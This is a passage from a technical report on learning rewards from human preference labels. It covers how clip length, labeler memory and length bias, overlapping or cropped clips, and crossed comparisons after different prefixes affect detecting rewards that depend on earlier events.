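Labelers who judge regret consider where an action leads, so even a one-step clip contains information about the long run. In Knox and colleagues' plots, clip length had no visible effect for these labelers, even where the correlation was significant. The number of answers was fixed in all four cases, so the 20-step datasets contained 20 times as much footage as the one-step datasets. The results agree with the finding that longer clips are more helpful per clip, but they don't show that longer clips are a better use of viewing time.

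### A formula with a best length

Assmus and colleagues analyze a budget of footage. Their labeler adds up the discounted rewards in a clip and then adds a guess about how well the agent will do afterwards if it carries on in the same way. The guess can be wrong by up to $\nu$. If labelers watch $N$ steps in total each time the agent is updated, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in estimating the agent's value is at most

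$$\frac{\sqrt{L\,\ln(2/\delta)/N}}{1-\gamma} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible discounted sum of rewards is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The term with the square root is sampling error. Each pair of clips uses $2L$ steps of footage, so a budget of $N$ steps gives $N/(2L)$ pairs. Longer clips mean fewer pairs, so this error grows with the square root of $L$. The other term is the labeler's error in guessing what happens after the clip ends. When a clip is one step long, the labeler's verdict is entirely a guess about what the action leads to. With a longer clip, the guess is about a later time, so discounting shrinks the error.

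Take $\gamma = 0.9$, so that the largest possible total is 10, with $\nu = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The formula then gives these results (worked out here):

| Steps watched, $N$ | Best clip length | Error bound at the best length | Error bound at 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 3.39 | 4.71 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 1.27 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 46 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

More footage reduces sampling error, so the designer can use longer clips. The best length is shorter when labelers guess the future more accurately. If their guesses are off by at most 1 instead of 5, the best length at $N$ = 10,000 drops from 34 steps to 15.

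The key example needs clips of at least 31 steps. With 1,000 steps of footage, or with the better labelers, the formula gives clips too short for any labeler to see that the treasure depends on the key. This follows from the formula's assumption of a Markov reward, under which showing two distant events together has no added value. Its optimum depends on the discount factor, the budget and the labelers' foresight, none of which depends on the lag between the two events.

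Using clips that are too long does little harm. At $N$ = 10,000, using 60 steps instead of 34 raises the error bound from 1.27 to 1.50, and 38% more footage would bring it back down. No amount of footage can make up for clips that are too short to show the dependence.

Assmus and colleagues tested the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in episodes of 1,000 steps. They tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps at six budgets, from one-sixteenth to twice their usual footage, and averaged the results over 4,000 random seeds. The best length rose with the budget, as the formula predicts.

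The clip lengths won't carry over to a project with human labelers. The usual budget was 90,000 steps per update, equivalent to 45 pairs of whole trajectories. With 20-step clips, that makes 2,250 pairs per update. A simulated labeler judged each pair 50 times, and training took 100 updates, for a total of about 11 million answers. The program also gave the simulated labelers the actual rewards from the rest of the run, so they didn't have to guess what would happen after a clip ended.

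Assmus and colleagues trained a language model to be less toxic by comparing single sentences instead of whole continuations. When they lengthened the continuations from 64 to 256 tokens, training on sentences reached low toxicity sooner, while two methods that compared whole continuations slowed down. An automatic classifier scored each sentence separately, so it could detect toxicity visible within a sentence but would miss a remark that is offensive only because of an earlier sentence.

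### Long clips and one-sided answers

The formula assumes the labeler reports each clip's exact value. Real labelers only say which clip is better or give a thumbs up or down, and these answers can become less informative as clips get longer.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each episode into equal segments and compare two kinds of feedback. In one, the labeler gives each segment a thumbs up with a probability that rises with its total reward, following the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, the labeler reports the total itself, with some noise. They measure how much reward the agent loses while it learns. With thumbs up or down, the bound on this loss contains the factor

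$$e^{L\,r_{\max}/2}$$

where $L$ is the segment length and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. For $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the factor is about 3.5 for 5-step segments, 520 for 25-step segments and 70 billion for 100-step segments. Du and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid nearly this much growth. In their simulations, with episodes of 100 steps, the loss exploded as they went from 20 segments per episode to one.

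Segment length hardly mattered when the feedback was each segment's total reward. Shorter segments give more observations, but each covers less of the episode, and the two effects cancel when the goal is to estimate the total for a whole episode. Longer segments therefore do harm mainly because the feedback is a yes-or-no answer. When a segment's total is large, the S-shaped curve for the probability of a thumbs up is almost flat, so good and very good segments both get a thumbs up nearly every time.

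Comparing two clips largely avoids this problem if the clips are similar. Suppose one clip is worth 10 and another is worth 9. Rated separately, they get a thumbs up 99.995% and 99.988% of the time, and it would take roughly 200,000 ratings of each to establish which is better. Compared directly, the better clip wins 73% of the time, and about 35 comparisons are enough. (Both counts come from a standard calculation for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.) Long clips work best when the two clips differ in few respects, because if a designer pairs a skilled agent's clip with a beginner's, the difference in value grows with every step and the answer soon becomes predictable.

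*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to tasks with too many states to list and allows segments of unequal length. Each segment adds a term to the paper's bound that grows exponentially with the segment's length, so for a given number of segments the bound is lowest when all have the same length. The paper leaves open whether a better method could benefit from unequal segments.

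In the key example, four equal segments of 25 steps never show the key and the treasure together, but one segment of 40 steps placed over both events, plus three of 20, would. Under the expression that Liu and colleagues derive for the effect of length, the unequal cuts raise the main factor in the bound by about 22% if rewards are at most 0.1 per step, and 21-fold if rewards can reach 0.5. A long segment is acceptable when little else in it earns or loses reward.

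### What labelers notice and remember

All these calculations assume that labelers take in everything a clip shows and weigh it fairly, which depends partly on their instructions. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only events they actually saw in the clip, and for Atari games they added, "Don't worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in". Contractors were not supposed to favor an agent for having more lives left or having reached a higher level. This advice is sensible for a Markov reward. For a history-dependent reward, it tells labelers to judge the clip as if nothing had happened before it, and a careless labeler might also ignore the early part of the clip itself. A designer looking for history dependence should ask labelers to judge the clip as a whole and to consider whether earlier events change the value of later ones.

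The contractors could also answer "can't tell", and Christiano and colleagues left those pairs out of the data. They suspect that confusing short clips explain why their agent never got past the first level of the game Q*bert with human labels. The share of "can't tell" answers at each clip length is an easy warning sign to measure, since it will be high if clips are too short to understand. This share won't reveal a missing key, though, because labelers can understand a clip of an agent walking into a treasure zone without seeing a key.

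If clips are too long, labelers can forget the early events. In a simple model made for this report, a labeler sees the agent take the key but remembers it 30 steps later only 60% of the time, and otherwise judges the clip as if there had been no key. With perfect memory, the labeler would choose a clip with the key and the treasure over a clip worth 0 in 73% of comparisons. With forgetting, the rate falls to 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 50% ≈ 64%, and the fitted value of the treasure is 0.57 instead of 1. The number of comparisons needed to detect the preference is inversely proportional to the square of the share remembered, so at 60% it is 2.8 times as large as with perfect memory. Lengthening a clip can therefore reduce the information it provides if forgetting loses more than the extra frames add.

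Forgetting makes a dependence look weaker than it is, but the peak-end effect could make one appear where none exists. The effect is a tendency to judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, with little regard for how long it lasted. Psychologists have seen it mostly in experiences that people live through, so its strength in comparisons of clips is uncertain. As an example, a labeler who scores a clip by averaging its best step and its last would give 1 to a clip that ends with the treasure, but 0.5 to a clip in which the agent finds the treasure earlier and then wanders about.

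Suppose the key has no effect on the treasure's value. In a 40-step clip, the key, which comes 30 steps before the treasure, is visible only when the treasure comes in the last ten steps. A labeler who remembers endings best will prefer those clips. A model that takes earlier steps as input could then wrongly assign the treasure a higher value when the key comes before it. To prevent this, the designer can compare clips that have the treasure at the same position, some with the key before it and some without.

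Instructions to labelers may also help. For two of the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues told contractors that doing well for a while and badly for a while was worse than staying in between throughout the clip. A labeler who follows this instruction can't prefer a clip just because of one excellent moment.

An AI judge doesn't need a few seconds to work out what is happening in a clip, and the price of its answer depends mostly on how much text or video it processes, which makes long clips more attractive. It can still miss a brief event far back in a long record, and a convincing explanation of its verdict doesn't prove that the event influenced the verdict. None of the experiments described above used an AI judge on long records of an agent's behavior or measured how much human labelers forget, and good performance on short clips isn't evidence that AI judges or humans can assess long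 ones reliably.

A designer can measure labelers' memory directly with a recall test, using clips in which the designer knows some visible early event, such as which door the agent came through. After each verdict, labelers answer a question about that event, and the designer compares accuracy at several lags. The questions draw attention to early events, so the test should come after the main labeling or use different people. For an AI judge, the designer should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

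### Choosing a length

A designer who suspects that the past matters should start from the longest plausible lag, $D$. A rough calculation then gives a length. (It is made here and assumes a fixed amount of footage, randomly placed clips in a long episode, and events rare enough that both clips in a pair seldom show them.) With clips of length $L$, the number of pairs is proportional to $1/L$, and the share of clips that show both events is proportional to $L-D$. The number of useful pairs is therefore proportional to

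$$\frac{L-D}{L}$$

At $L = D$ this is 0. At twice the lag it reaches half its upper limit, and at three times the lag two-thirds.

If nothing else in the clips earns reward, longer is always better, though less and less so. Otherwise the other rewards make some answers one-sided. If they vary independently from step to step, the typical difference between two clips grows with the square root of $L$. Once that difference is large, the share of close comparisons falls in the same proportion, and the information about the dependence is proportional to

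$$\frac{L-D}{L^{3/2}}$$

This is greatest at $L = 3D$, and it stays within 10% of its maximum from $2D$ to $5D$.

So a reasonable rule is to make clips two to three times as long as the longest suspected lag, or to use whole trajectories if they are shorter than that. In the key example, this means clips of 60 to 90 steps. The lower end is better if labelers forget earlier events in the recall test. If the usual considerations, such as viewing time or the formula of Assmus and colleagues, already call for longer clips, the designer can keep them. If nobody can name a longest lag, at least some of the labels should go to whole trajectories.

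Clip length can vary from pair to pair, as long as the two clips in each pair are the same length. Short clips are good for learning the ordinary rewards and how they are divided among steps, so a designer might use most of the budget on short clips and reserve enough to label the long clips needed to reveal dependence on distant earlier events. The reward model must then read each clip from its first frame.

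The budget determines whether the chosen length is feasible. The next table estimates the labeling needed to detect the dependence in the key example, with episodes of 100 steps. We assume that one run in ten contains the key and then the treasure, that these events can occur anywhere in the run, and that nothing else earns reward. We also assume that labelers remember everything in a clip and judge it as if nothing had happened before it. Detection takes about 35 pairs in which exactly one clip shows both events. Runs with only the key or only the treasure must also be common enough to show that neither is worth anything alone. We calculate the hours using four seconds for a 25-step clip, in line with the pace Christiano and colleagues report, and proportionally more for longer clips.

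| Clip length | Labels | Steps watched | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 12,300 | 761,000 | 17 |
| 40 | 1,240 | 99,000 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 430 | 51,000 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 190 | 39,000 | 0.9 |

Whole trajectories take the least labeling time here because they are only about three times as long as the lag, but they don't determine the split. Clips of 60 steps take slightly more time but provide some information about the split. If labelers remember the key only 60% of the time, the number of labels needed rises from 430 to about 1,200.

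When the budget is too small, shortening the clips increases the shortfall, since going from 60 steps to 40 nearly triples the number of labels needed. It is better to collect more runs in which both events happen. Raising their share from one in ten to one in five cuts the number of labels needed almost in half.

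## Using overlapping clips and clips extended backwards

Clips of the same trajectory differ only in which steps they show, so a designer can compare several of them to find out whether an earlier event changes the value of a later one, and roughly how far back the earlier event is. Random clips differ in many ways at once, so a designer can rarely trace a preference between two of them to a single event.

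### When the shared middle cancels

Take two 40-step clips of the run in the key example, one showing steps 26 to 65 and the other steps 36 to 75. They share steps 36 to 65. If the reward is Markov, the shared steps are worth the same in both clips, so they cancel and only the ends matter:

$$G_{26:65} - G_{36:75} = \sum_{t=26}^{35} r(x_t) - \sum_{t=66}^{75} r(x_t)$$

When two clips are offset by one step, they differ only in the step that drops out and the step that comes in. Overlapping clips can therefore show how a total reward is divided among the steps, which labels on whole trajectories do not determine. If taking the key at step 35 gives a reward of 0.3, the clip of steps 6 to 35 has a total 0.3 higher than the clip of steps 5 to 34. If only the treasure is rewarded, the two totals are equal.

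When the reward depends on history, the shared steps can be worth more in one clip than in the other. The clip of steps 26 to 65 shows the agent taking the key and reaching the treasure, so it is worth 1. The clip of steps 36 to 75 also shows the agent reaching the treasure, but it starts just after the agent takes the key. A labeler who assumes nothing happened before the clip values it at 0, and labelers prefer the earlier clip 73% of the time. A Markov model gives the shared steps the same value in both clips, so it can fit this preference only through the steps the clips don't share. It therefore values steps 26 to 35, where the agent takes the key, at 1 more than steps 66 to 75, and an agent trained on that reward would fetch keys and ignore treasure.

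A reward model that takes history as input can assign the shared steps different rewards in each clip. In Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer, the weights on those steps can also differ between clips, even when the rewards are the same. So if the shared steps' contributions don't cancel in such a model, that alone isn't evidence of history dependence.

### The four-clip identity

To separate a key that is valuable in itself from a key that makes the treasure valuable, the designer also needs clips that stop before the treasure. Let $W(i,j)$ be the value of the clip from step $i$ to step $j$, and let $r_i(j)$ be the reward for step $j$ when the clip starts at step $i$. (The derivation is made here. It assumes that a clip's value is the sum of its rewards and that labelers treat the unseen past as empty.) Adding step $j$ to the end of a clip doesn't change the rewards before it, so

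$$W(i,j) - W(i,j-1) = r_i(j)$$

The same holds for a clip that starts one step later, with $r_{i+1}(j)$ on the right. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$W(i,j) - W(i+1,j) - W(i,j-1) + W(i+1,j-1) = r_i(j) - r_{i+1}(j)$$

The right-hand side is the change in the reward at step $j$ when step $i$ becomes visible. For a Markov reward it is always 0. In the key example, with $i = 35$ and $j = 65$, it is 1:

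| Steps shown | Events shown | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 65 | Key and treasure | 1 |
| 36 to 65 | Treasure | 0 |
| 35 to 64 | Key | 0 |
| 36 to 64 | Neither | 0 |

If the key gave a reward of 0.3 by itself and the treasure gave 0.7 to an agent holding the key, the result would be 1 − 0 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.7, which is the part of the treasure's reward that depends on the key.

A constant bonus $c$ for every step cancels out, because if the longest clip has $n$ steps, the bonus adds $cn - c(n-1) - c(n-1) + c(n-2) = 0$. This matters because comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine $c$. The identity also works for blocks of steps. For example, removing ten steps from the start and ten from the end gives the total change in reward over the last ten steps when the first ten become visible.

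### When labelers fill in the past

If labelers can't see whether the agent took the key and guess that it did with probability $q$, the clip of steps 36 to 65 is worth $q$ instead of 0, and the effect measured from the four clips is $1-q$, or 0.6 when $q = 0.4$. If labelers learn from a caption that the agent has the key, the measured effect is 0, because seeing step 35 adds nothing they didn't know.

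People do seem to guess generously about context they can't see. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, asked crowdworkers to judge replies from 40 conversations about movie recommendations. The workers saw the same replies with none, some or all of the preceding conversation. With less context, they rated more replies as relevant and useful. Siro and colleagues think the workers made assumptions about what the user had asked for earlier. A labeler who is equally generous about the key would use a high $q$ and make the dependence look weak, so the instructions should state what to assume about the unseen past. The same study supports using captions, because workers who saw only the user's opening request gave ratings about as consistent as those who saw the full conversation, with much less effort.

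Labelers can hide the effect completely if they count expected future reward. The clip of steps 35 to 64 ends with the agent holding the key one step from the treasure, so these labelers value it at 1, and the four clips give 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The designer can avoid this by asking labelers to count only what happens inside the clip, or by using the crossed comparisons in the next section, which can run to the end of the episode. Looking ahead does not cause a false alarm when the reward is Markov, because expected future reward depends only on the clip's last state and cancels between clips that end in the same state.

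Labelers who judge a clip by its best moment can cause a negative result. Suppose the key and the treasure are each worth 1, regardless of the other. Such a labeler gives 1 to the clip with both, 1 to each clip with only one of them, and 0 to the clip with neither, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A designer who gets a negative result should check for this habit before concluding that the key makes the treasure less valuable.

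### Comparing clips of unequal length

One way to measure the identity is to take the difference in log-odds between two comparisons: steps 35 to 65 against steps 36 to 65, and steps 35 to 64 against steps 36 to 64. But each comparison pairs a longer clip with a shorter one, and labelers may favor a clip just for being longer.

The evidence for this length bias comes from text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews studies in which annotators tended to choose the longer of two responses. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked 51 lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. They chose the better document 67% of the time, but the better documents were usually longer. Returning lawyers then judged 300 pairs in which the researchers had reversed which document was longer. About two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length,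 if being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. Some of this may not be bias, because good legal work may need more words. The effect could also be weaker or stronger for clips of behavior.

If every extra step adds the same amount to the log-odds, the bias cancels, as a constant bonus does. Other forms of bias cancel only partly. Suppose doubling a clip's length adds 1 to the log-odds, and the designer uses ten-step blocks to compare 40 steps with 30, then 30 with 20. The bias adds 0.415 to the first comparison and 0.585 to the second, so subtracting the second from the first leaves an error of −0.17.

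To avoid the problem, the designer can compare each of the four clips with an uneventful clip of the same length, such as one of aimless wandering. If each step of wandering is worth the same, the reference clips cancel too. However, this method needs more labels. Detecting an effect of 1 takes about 540 labels with the four reference clips, compared with about 140 with the two direct comparisons. Both counts assume independent labels, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Direct comparisons are reasonable for a pilot, and reference clips can then be used to confirm anything it finds.

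### Extending the clip backwards

The four clips test one earlier step or block, which the designer must pick. A designer who doesn't know where to look can fix the end of the clip, move its start back one block at a time, and plot how often labelers prefer the clip to a reference clip of equal length. The designer needs two curves, one for clips that end just after the later event and one for clips that end just before it.

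The next table gives the expected preferences in three cases. In the key case, the agent enters the treasure zone at step 65 as before. In the charging case, a simplified version of the Charger task of Early and colleagues, the agent charges from step 21 to step 50, and each step of charging adds one-thirtieth to the treasure's reward at step 65. In the coin case, the agent picks up a coin worth 1 by itself at step 35, and the treasure gives no reward.

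| First step shown | Key, clip ends at 70 | Charging, clip ends at 70 | Coin, clip ends at 70 | Coin, clip ends at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 41 | 50% | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| 31 | 73% | 66% | 73% | 73% |
| 21 or earlier | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The key and the coin produce the same curve when clips end at step 70. When clips end at step 60, the coin's curve still jumps, but the key's curve and the charging curve stay at 50%. The designer should therefore convert the curves for the two end steps to log-odds and plot the difference between them. For a Markov reward, this difference is the same at every starting step.

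Six starting steps and two endings make 12 comparisons, or about 1,600 labels at the precision used above. That is several times the previous section's estimate for detecting the dependence with random 60-step clips, so backward extension is better for locating a dependence than for first detecting one. Using an AI judge makes the labels much cheaper.

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, used the same idea to study language models. They gave a model more and more of the text before a word, up to 1,023 tokens, and recorded how its prediction of that word changed. The predictions mostly changed gradually, with rare large changes that often came when an important word entered the context, as when "owl" helped the model predict "birds". They suggest moving in larger strides to save computation. Their method is valid because these models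 train on chunks of text that can begin anywhere in a document. Human labelers have no such training, which is another reason to tell them how to treat a clip that begins in the middle of an episode.

### Reading the curve

A jump between starting steps 41 and 31 means something in steps 31 to 40 affects the reward at step 65, so the lag is between 25 and 34 steps. Repeating the procedure one step at a time within that block narrows down the lag.

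The jump doesn't prove that this event matters on its own or that earlier events don't matter. Cífka and Liutkus warn that their scores show how important a word is given the text after it, not by itself. If the agent takes a key at step 15 and another at step 35, only the later key produces a jump, because the treasure already has its full value by the time the clip reaches the earlier one. If the treasure requires both a map from step 15 and a key from step 35, the curve stays flat at the key and jumps at the map.

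The jump marks the point where the visible history becomes sufficient for this run. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines the reward memory length of a task as the smallest number of recent observations that gives the same expected reward as the full history. In the example run, 31 observations are enough. But the definition covers every possible history, so a single run gives only a lower bound. If the agent can take the key at any time, the reward memory length is close to the length of the episode.

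A slow drift can mean that the dependence is gradual, as with charging. It can also come from averaging over runs in which the agent took the key at different times, since jumps at different places average into a slope. Plotting some runs separately will show whether this has happened.

Guessing also makes the curve drift. In a run where the agent never takes the key, labelers who start from $q = 0.4$ prefer the shortest clip 60% of the time. Each added block without a key makes them less confident that the agent has one, so the curve slopes down to 50%. In a run with the key, the curve slopes down and then jumps.

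The labelers' consistency may also change with the amount of history. Siro and colleagues measured agreement between workers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. As they added context, kappa for relevance rose from 0.53 to 0.61 to 0.70, while kappa for usefulness rose from 0.64 to 0.68, then fell to 0.56. More consistent labelers produce larger log-odds for the same difference in value, so an existing preference can grow with clip length even if the past is irrelevant. Showing labelers control clips at each length would reveal this effect, provided the difference in value between the clips is known and doesn't depend on history.

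A flat line is weak evidence that the reward doesn't depend on earlier events unless the clips reach back far enough and the run contains the event that matters. For example, if the agent never took the key, labelers who assume nothing relevant happened before the clip will value the treasure at 0 however much history they see. The designer should extend at least some clips back to the first step of the episode and use runs with varied histories.

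### Labels that share footage

A designer can cut dozens of overlapping clips from one run, but their labels are not independent. If the agent stumbles at step 50, almost every clip shows the stumble and gets a lower rating. Ordinary confidence intervals are calculated as if the labels were independent, so they are too narrow.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem in tests that ask language models several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. The correction depends on how strongly the answers within a group correlate. For groups of $m$ labels with correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$.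 With 20 labels from each of 20 runs and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.7, and the 400 labels carry about as much information as 138 independent ones.

The simplest remedy is to resample whole trajectories. The designer draws trajectories at random with replacement, keeps all of each one's labels, recalculates the four-clip result, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for evaluating language models, includes this kind of resampling. Resampling needs a reasonable number of trajectories. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that standard intervals can fail on small grouped datasets even after the usual correction, and that a Bayesian model of the groups does better. With a fixed budget, collecting a few labels from each of many trajectories is usually better than collecting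 many labels from each of a few.

When the two clips in a pair come from different runs, as with reference clips, each label belongs to two groups. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) gives a standard-error correction for pairs that share a member and extends it to logistic regression, the method used to fit the Bradley–Terry model. In the paper's simulations, ignoring shared members greatly understated the standard errors, while the correction was reliable from about 50 to 100 members. Reusing one reference clip in every pair is especially risky because any oddity in it affects every label.

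Overlapping clips also let a labeler's memory of one clip affect their judgment of another, and no statistical correction can fix this. A labeler who has watched steps 31 to 70 knows that the agent took the key, and will remember this when judging steps 41 to 70. Each person should therefore judge clips from a given run only once, or judge them in order from shortest to longest. An AI judge should start each comparison with no record of the others.

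### Cropping as data augmentation

Some training methods cut overlapping clips automatically to get more training examples from each label. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique for reward learning. It starts with a labeled pair of 60-step clips, chooses a random length between 45 and 55 steps, and cuts a piece of that length from a random position in each clip. The shorter pair keeps the original label, on the reasoning that a person would probably have the same preference between slightly shifted or shortened clips.

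SURF also has the reward model label extra pairs when it is confident of the answer. With both techniques, a simulated robot arm trained on 400 comparisons learned to open a window as well as one trained on the true reward, while the method that SURF builds on needed about 2,500. Cropping alone also helped on a walking task. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes 20 crops of 35 to 45 steps from each labeled 50-step pair and reports that cropping helps in most cases. In both studies, a script labeled the pairs by adding up the reward at each step. In walking, one stretch looks much like the next, so cropping usually leaves the label correct.

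It doesn't survive if the crop removes the key and keeps the treasure. The piece then shows a treasure without a key, which should be worth 0, but it inherits a label that the clip earned with both. How often this happens depends on where the key is. In a 60-step clip with a lag of 30 and the cropping rule of Park and colleagues, it affects 90% of crops if the key is in the first frame, 50% if it is in the fifth and 13% if it is in the tenth. Averaged over all clips that show both events, it affects one crop in six. With 50-step clips and crops of 35 to 45 steps, it affects one in four, or about five of the 20 crops from each pair. (These counts are worked out here and assume that every position of the two events in the clip is equally likely.)

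Cropping trains the model to rank a clip the same way with or without its opening steps, which pushes the four-clip result toward 0. Even if the labelers' choices showed that the reward depends on those steps, cropping trains the model to ignore that dependence.

Removing the end of a recording is less harmful in this respect, because every remaining step keeps its full history. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on text replies cut to their opening part. For models trained on human-written replies, the score in a safety category was 0.79 with full replies, 0.80 with the first half and 0.76 with the first quarter. These scores do not show the effect of removing the beginning.

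Assigning new labels to the cropped clips avoids the assumption. *RoboReward* (2026) cuts videos of successful robot tasks short and gives the shortened versions lower scores. Another option, which takes less work, is to let the reward model read the whole labeled clip but add up only the rewards for the steps in the crop. The key is then still in the model's input when it scores the treasure. To check whether cropping has done damage, the designer can train one reward model with it and one without, and calculate the four-clip result for each on the same held-out trajectories.

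## Comparing the same continuations after different prefixes

Overlapping clips vary how much of the past a labeler sees. A more direct method is to vary the past itself, by having labelers compare the same two continuations after each of two different prefixes and checking whether their preference changes. The recordings can cover the whole episode, so labelers don't have to guess what happened earlier. Both recordings in a pair have the same length, so labelers can't prefer one just because it is longer.

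### One shared prefix

Cutting a trajectory at some step divides it into a prefix before the cut and a continuation after it. In a shared-prefix comparison, two trajectories have the same prefix and different continuations. In the key example, the cut comes after step 50, and the agent takes the key at step 35 in both trajectories. In continuation $a$ it enters the treasure zone at step 65, and in continuation $b$ it wanders and earns nothing. Labelers choose the trajectory with the treasure 73% of the time.

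Write $G(ha)$ for the total reward of prefix $h$ followed by continuation $a$. It is the sum of the reward earned during the prefix, $R(h)$, and the reward earned afterwards, $C(a \mid h)$, which may depend on the prefix. The difference between the two trajectories is

$$G(ha) - G(hb) = [R(h) + C(a \mid h)] - [R(h) + C(b \mid h)] = C(a \mid h) - C(b \mid h)$$

The prefix's own reward cancels when the two trajectories are compared, even if rewards inside the prefix depend on history, because both trajectories have the same history up to step 50. If the agent had also picked up ten coins on its way to the key, labelers would still choose the treasure 73% of the time.

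A Markov reward that assigns 1 to any visit to the treasure zone predicts exactly the same 73% rate, so we can't conclude from that rate that the treasure's value depends on the key. The labels measure a single difference between the two continuations, and a Markov reward can always reproduce it by assigning that difference to a step that occurs in only one of them.

### The crossed comparison

To fix this, labelers compare the same two continuations, $a$ and $b$, after a second prefix as well. Let $h_1$ be the prefix with the key, and let $h_0$ be one in which the agent walks past the key and arrives at the same place at step 50.

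| Prefix | Total with treasure | Total with wandering | Labelers who choose the treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| No key | 0 | 0 | 50% |

This is a crossed comparison. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of labelers who choose the treasure after $h_1$ and $h_0$, the difference between the two log-odds is the interaction contrast:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = [G(h_1a) - G(h_1b)] - [G(h_0a) - G(h_0b)]$$

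The second equality assumes the Bradley–Terry model. In the example, $\Delta = 1 - 0 = 1$, which is how much the key adds to the value of the treasure. If taking the key also gave a reward of 0.3 by itself, $\Delta$ would still be 1.

The four-clip identity has the same form, but in that identity the designer hides the key from the labeler, whereas in this comparison the agent actually doesn't take the key.

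The continuations must differ in the event whose value might depend on the past. If both visited the treasure zone by different routes, the key would add 1 to each and the contrast would be 0, even though the reward still depends on history. A contrast of 0 means only that changing the prefix shifts the reward of these two continuations by the same amount.

### Why the prefixes must end in the same state

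Suppose the agent stands beside the treasure zone after the prefix with the key, but must cross a muddy field to reach it after the other prefix. A Markov reward that penalizes mud would make the treasure route less attractive after the second prefix, so the contrast would differ from 0 even though the reward doesn't depend on history. Each continuation must therefore consist of the same states and actions after both prefixes, which is possible only if both prefixes end in the same state.

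"State" here means everything the Markov reward being tested takes as input. If the designer has already included "holding the key" in the state, the two prefixes end in different states, so a contrast of 1 is not evidence against a Markov reward. The designer can then test whether that one bit is enough by comparing two prefixes that both contain the key but differ in other ways.

The prefixes should also have the same length. In the Timer task of Early and colleagues, the treasure zone's reward depends on the time, so starting a continuation 20 steps later can change its value even if nothing else about the past matters. In a simulator, it is fairly easy to produce two prefixes that end in the same state. Recorded data and language models need other methods, which the next section covers.

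### Equal rates under every Markov reward

If the reward is Markov, both prefixes must give the same preference rate. (The proof is made here. It assumes that the chance of choosing a trajectory is some function $F$ of the difference in total reward, and that $F$ is the same after both prefixes.) Under a Markov reward, a continuation's value is the sum of $r(x_t)$ over its steps. The steps are the same after both prefixes, so $C(a \mid h_1) = C(a \mid h_0)$, and we can write simply $C(a)$. The same holds for $b$. Therefore

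$$p_1 = F\big(C(a) - C(b)\big) = p_0$$

The proof does not depend on the shape of $F$, which could be the Bradley–Terry curve, a different S-shaped curve, or the curve of labelers who answer at random 10% of the time. A designer needs to know $F$ to express the contrast in units of reward, but not to test whether the contrast is zero.

When the reward is Markov, labelers who judge regret instead of partial return also prefer one continuation over the other at the same rate after both prefixes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives a general model in which a labeler adds up some function $g$ of each step. For labelers who judge partial return, $g$ is the reward. For labelers who judge regret, $g$ is the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best available action and negative for any other. Whatever $g$ is,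 its sum over the prefix cancels in each comparison, and its sum over each continuation is the same after both prefixes.

So if the rates differ, either no Markov reward on the chosen state can be right or labelers break one of the assumptions, for instance by being more careful after one prefix than after the other.

### When the majority reverses

In the key example as it stands, differences in how carefully labelers answer can look like a reward that depends on the key. Suppose the treasure is worth 1 with or without the key, so the reward is Markov, but labelers find the prefix without the key so dull that they stop watching and answer at random. They choose the treasure 73% of the time after the prefix with the key and 50% after the prefix without it, just as they would if the treasure needed the key.

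Careless labelers move the rate toward 50% but not past it. If a majority chooses the treasure after one prefix and a majority chooses wandering after the other, no Markov reward can explain this reversal, however much the labelers' care varies. A reversal is therefore stronger evidence than a change in the size of the majority. This holds if the designer randomizes which recording comes first, so that a habit of choosing the first one cancels out.

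In an everyday example from Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gasoline has the same role as the key. A commuter with ten gallons of gasoline would rather have a car than a bicycle, but with no gasoline she would rather have the bicycle.

A designer can often produce a reversal on purpose. In the example, let the route to the treasure cross some mud that costs 0.5:

| Prefix | Total with treasure | Total with wandering | Labelers who choose the treasure |
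|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| No key | −0.5 | 0 | 38% |

The contrast is still 1 because the penalty applies after both prefixes. A coin worth 0.5 on the wandering route would have the same effect.

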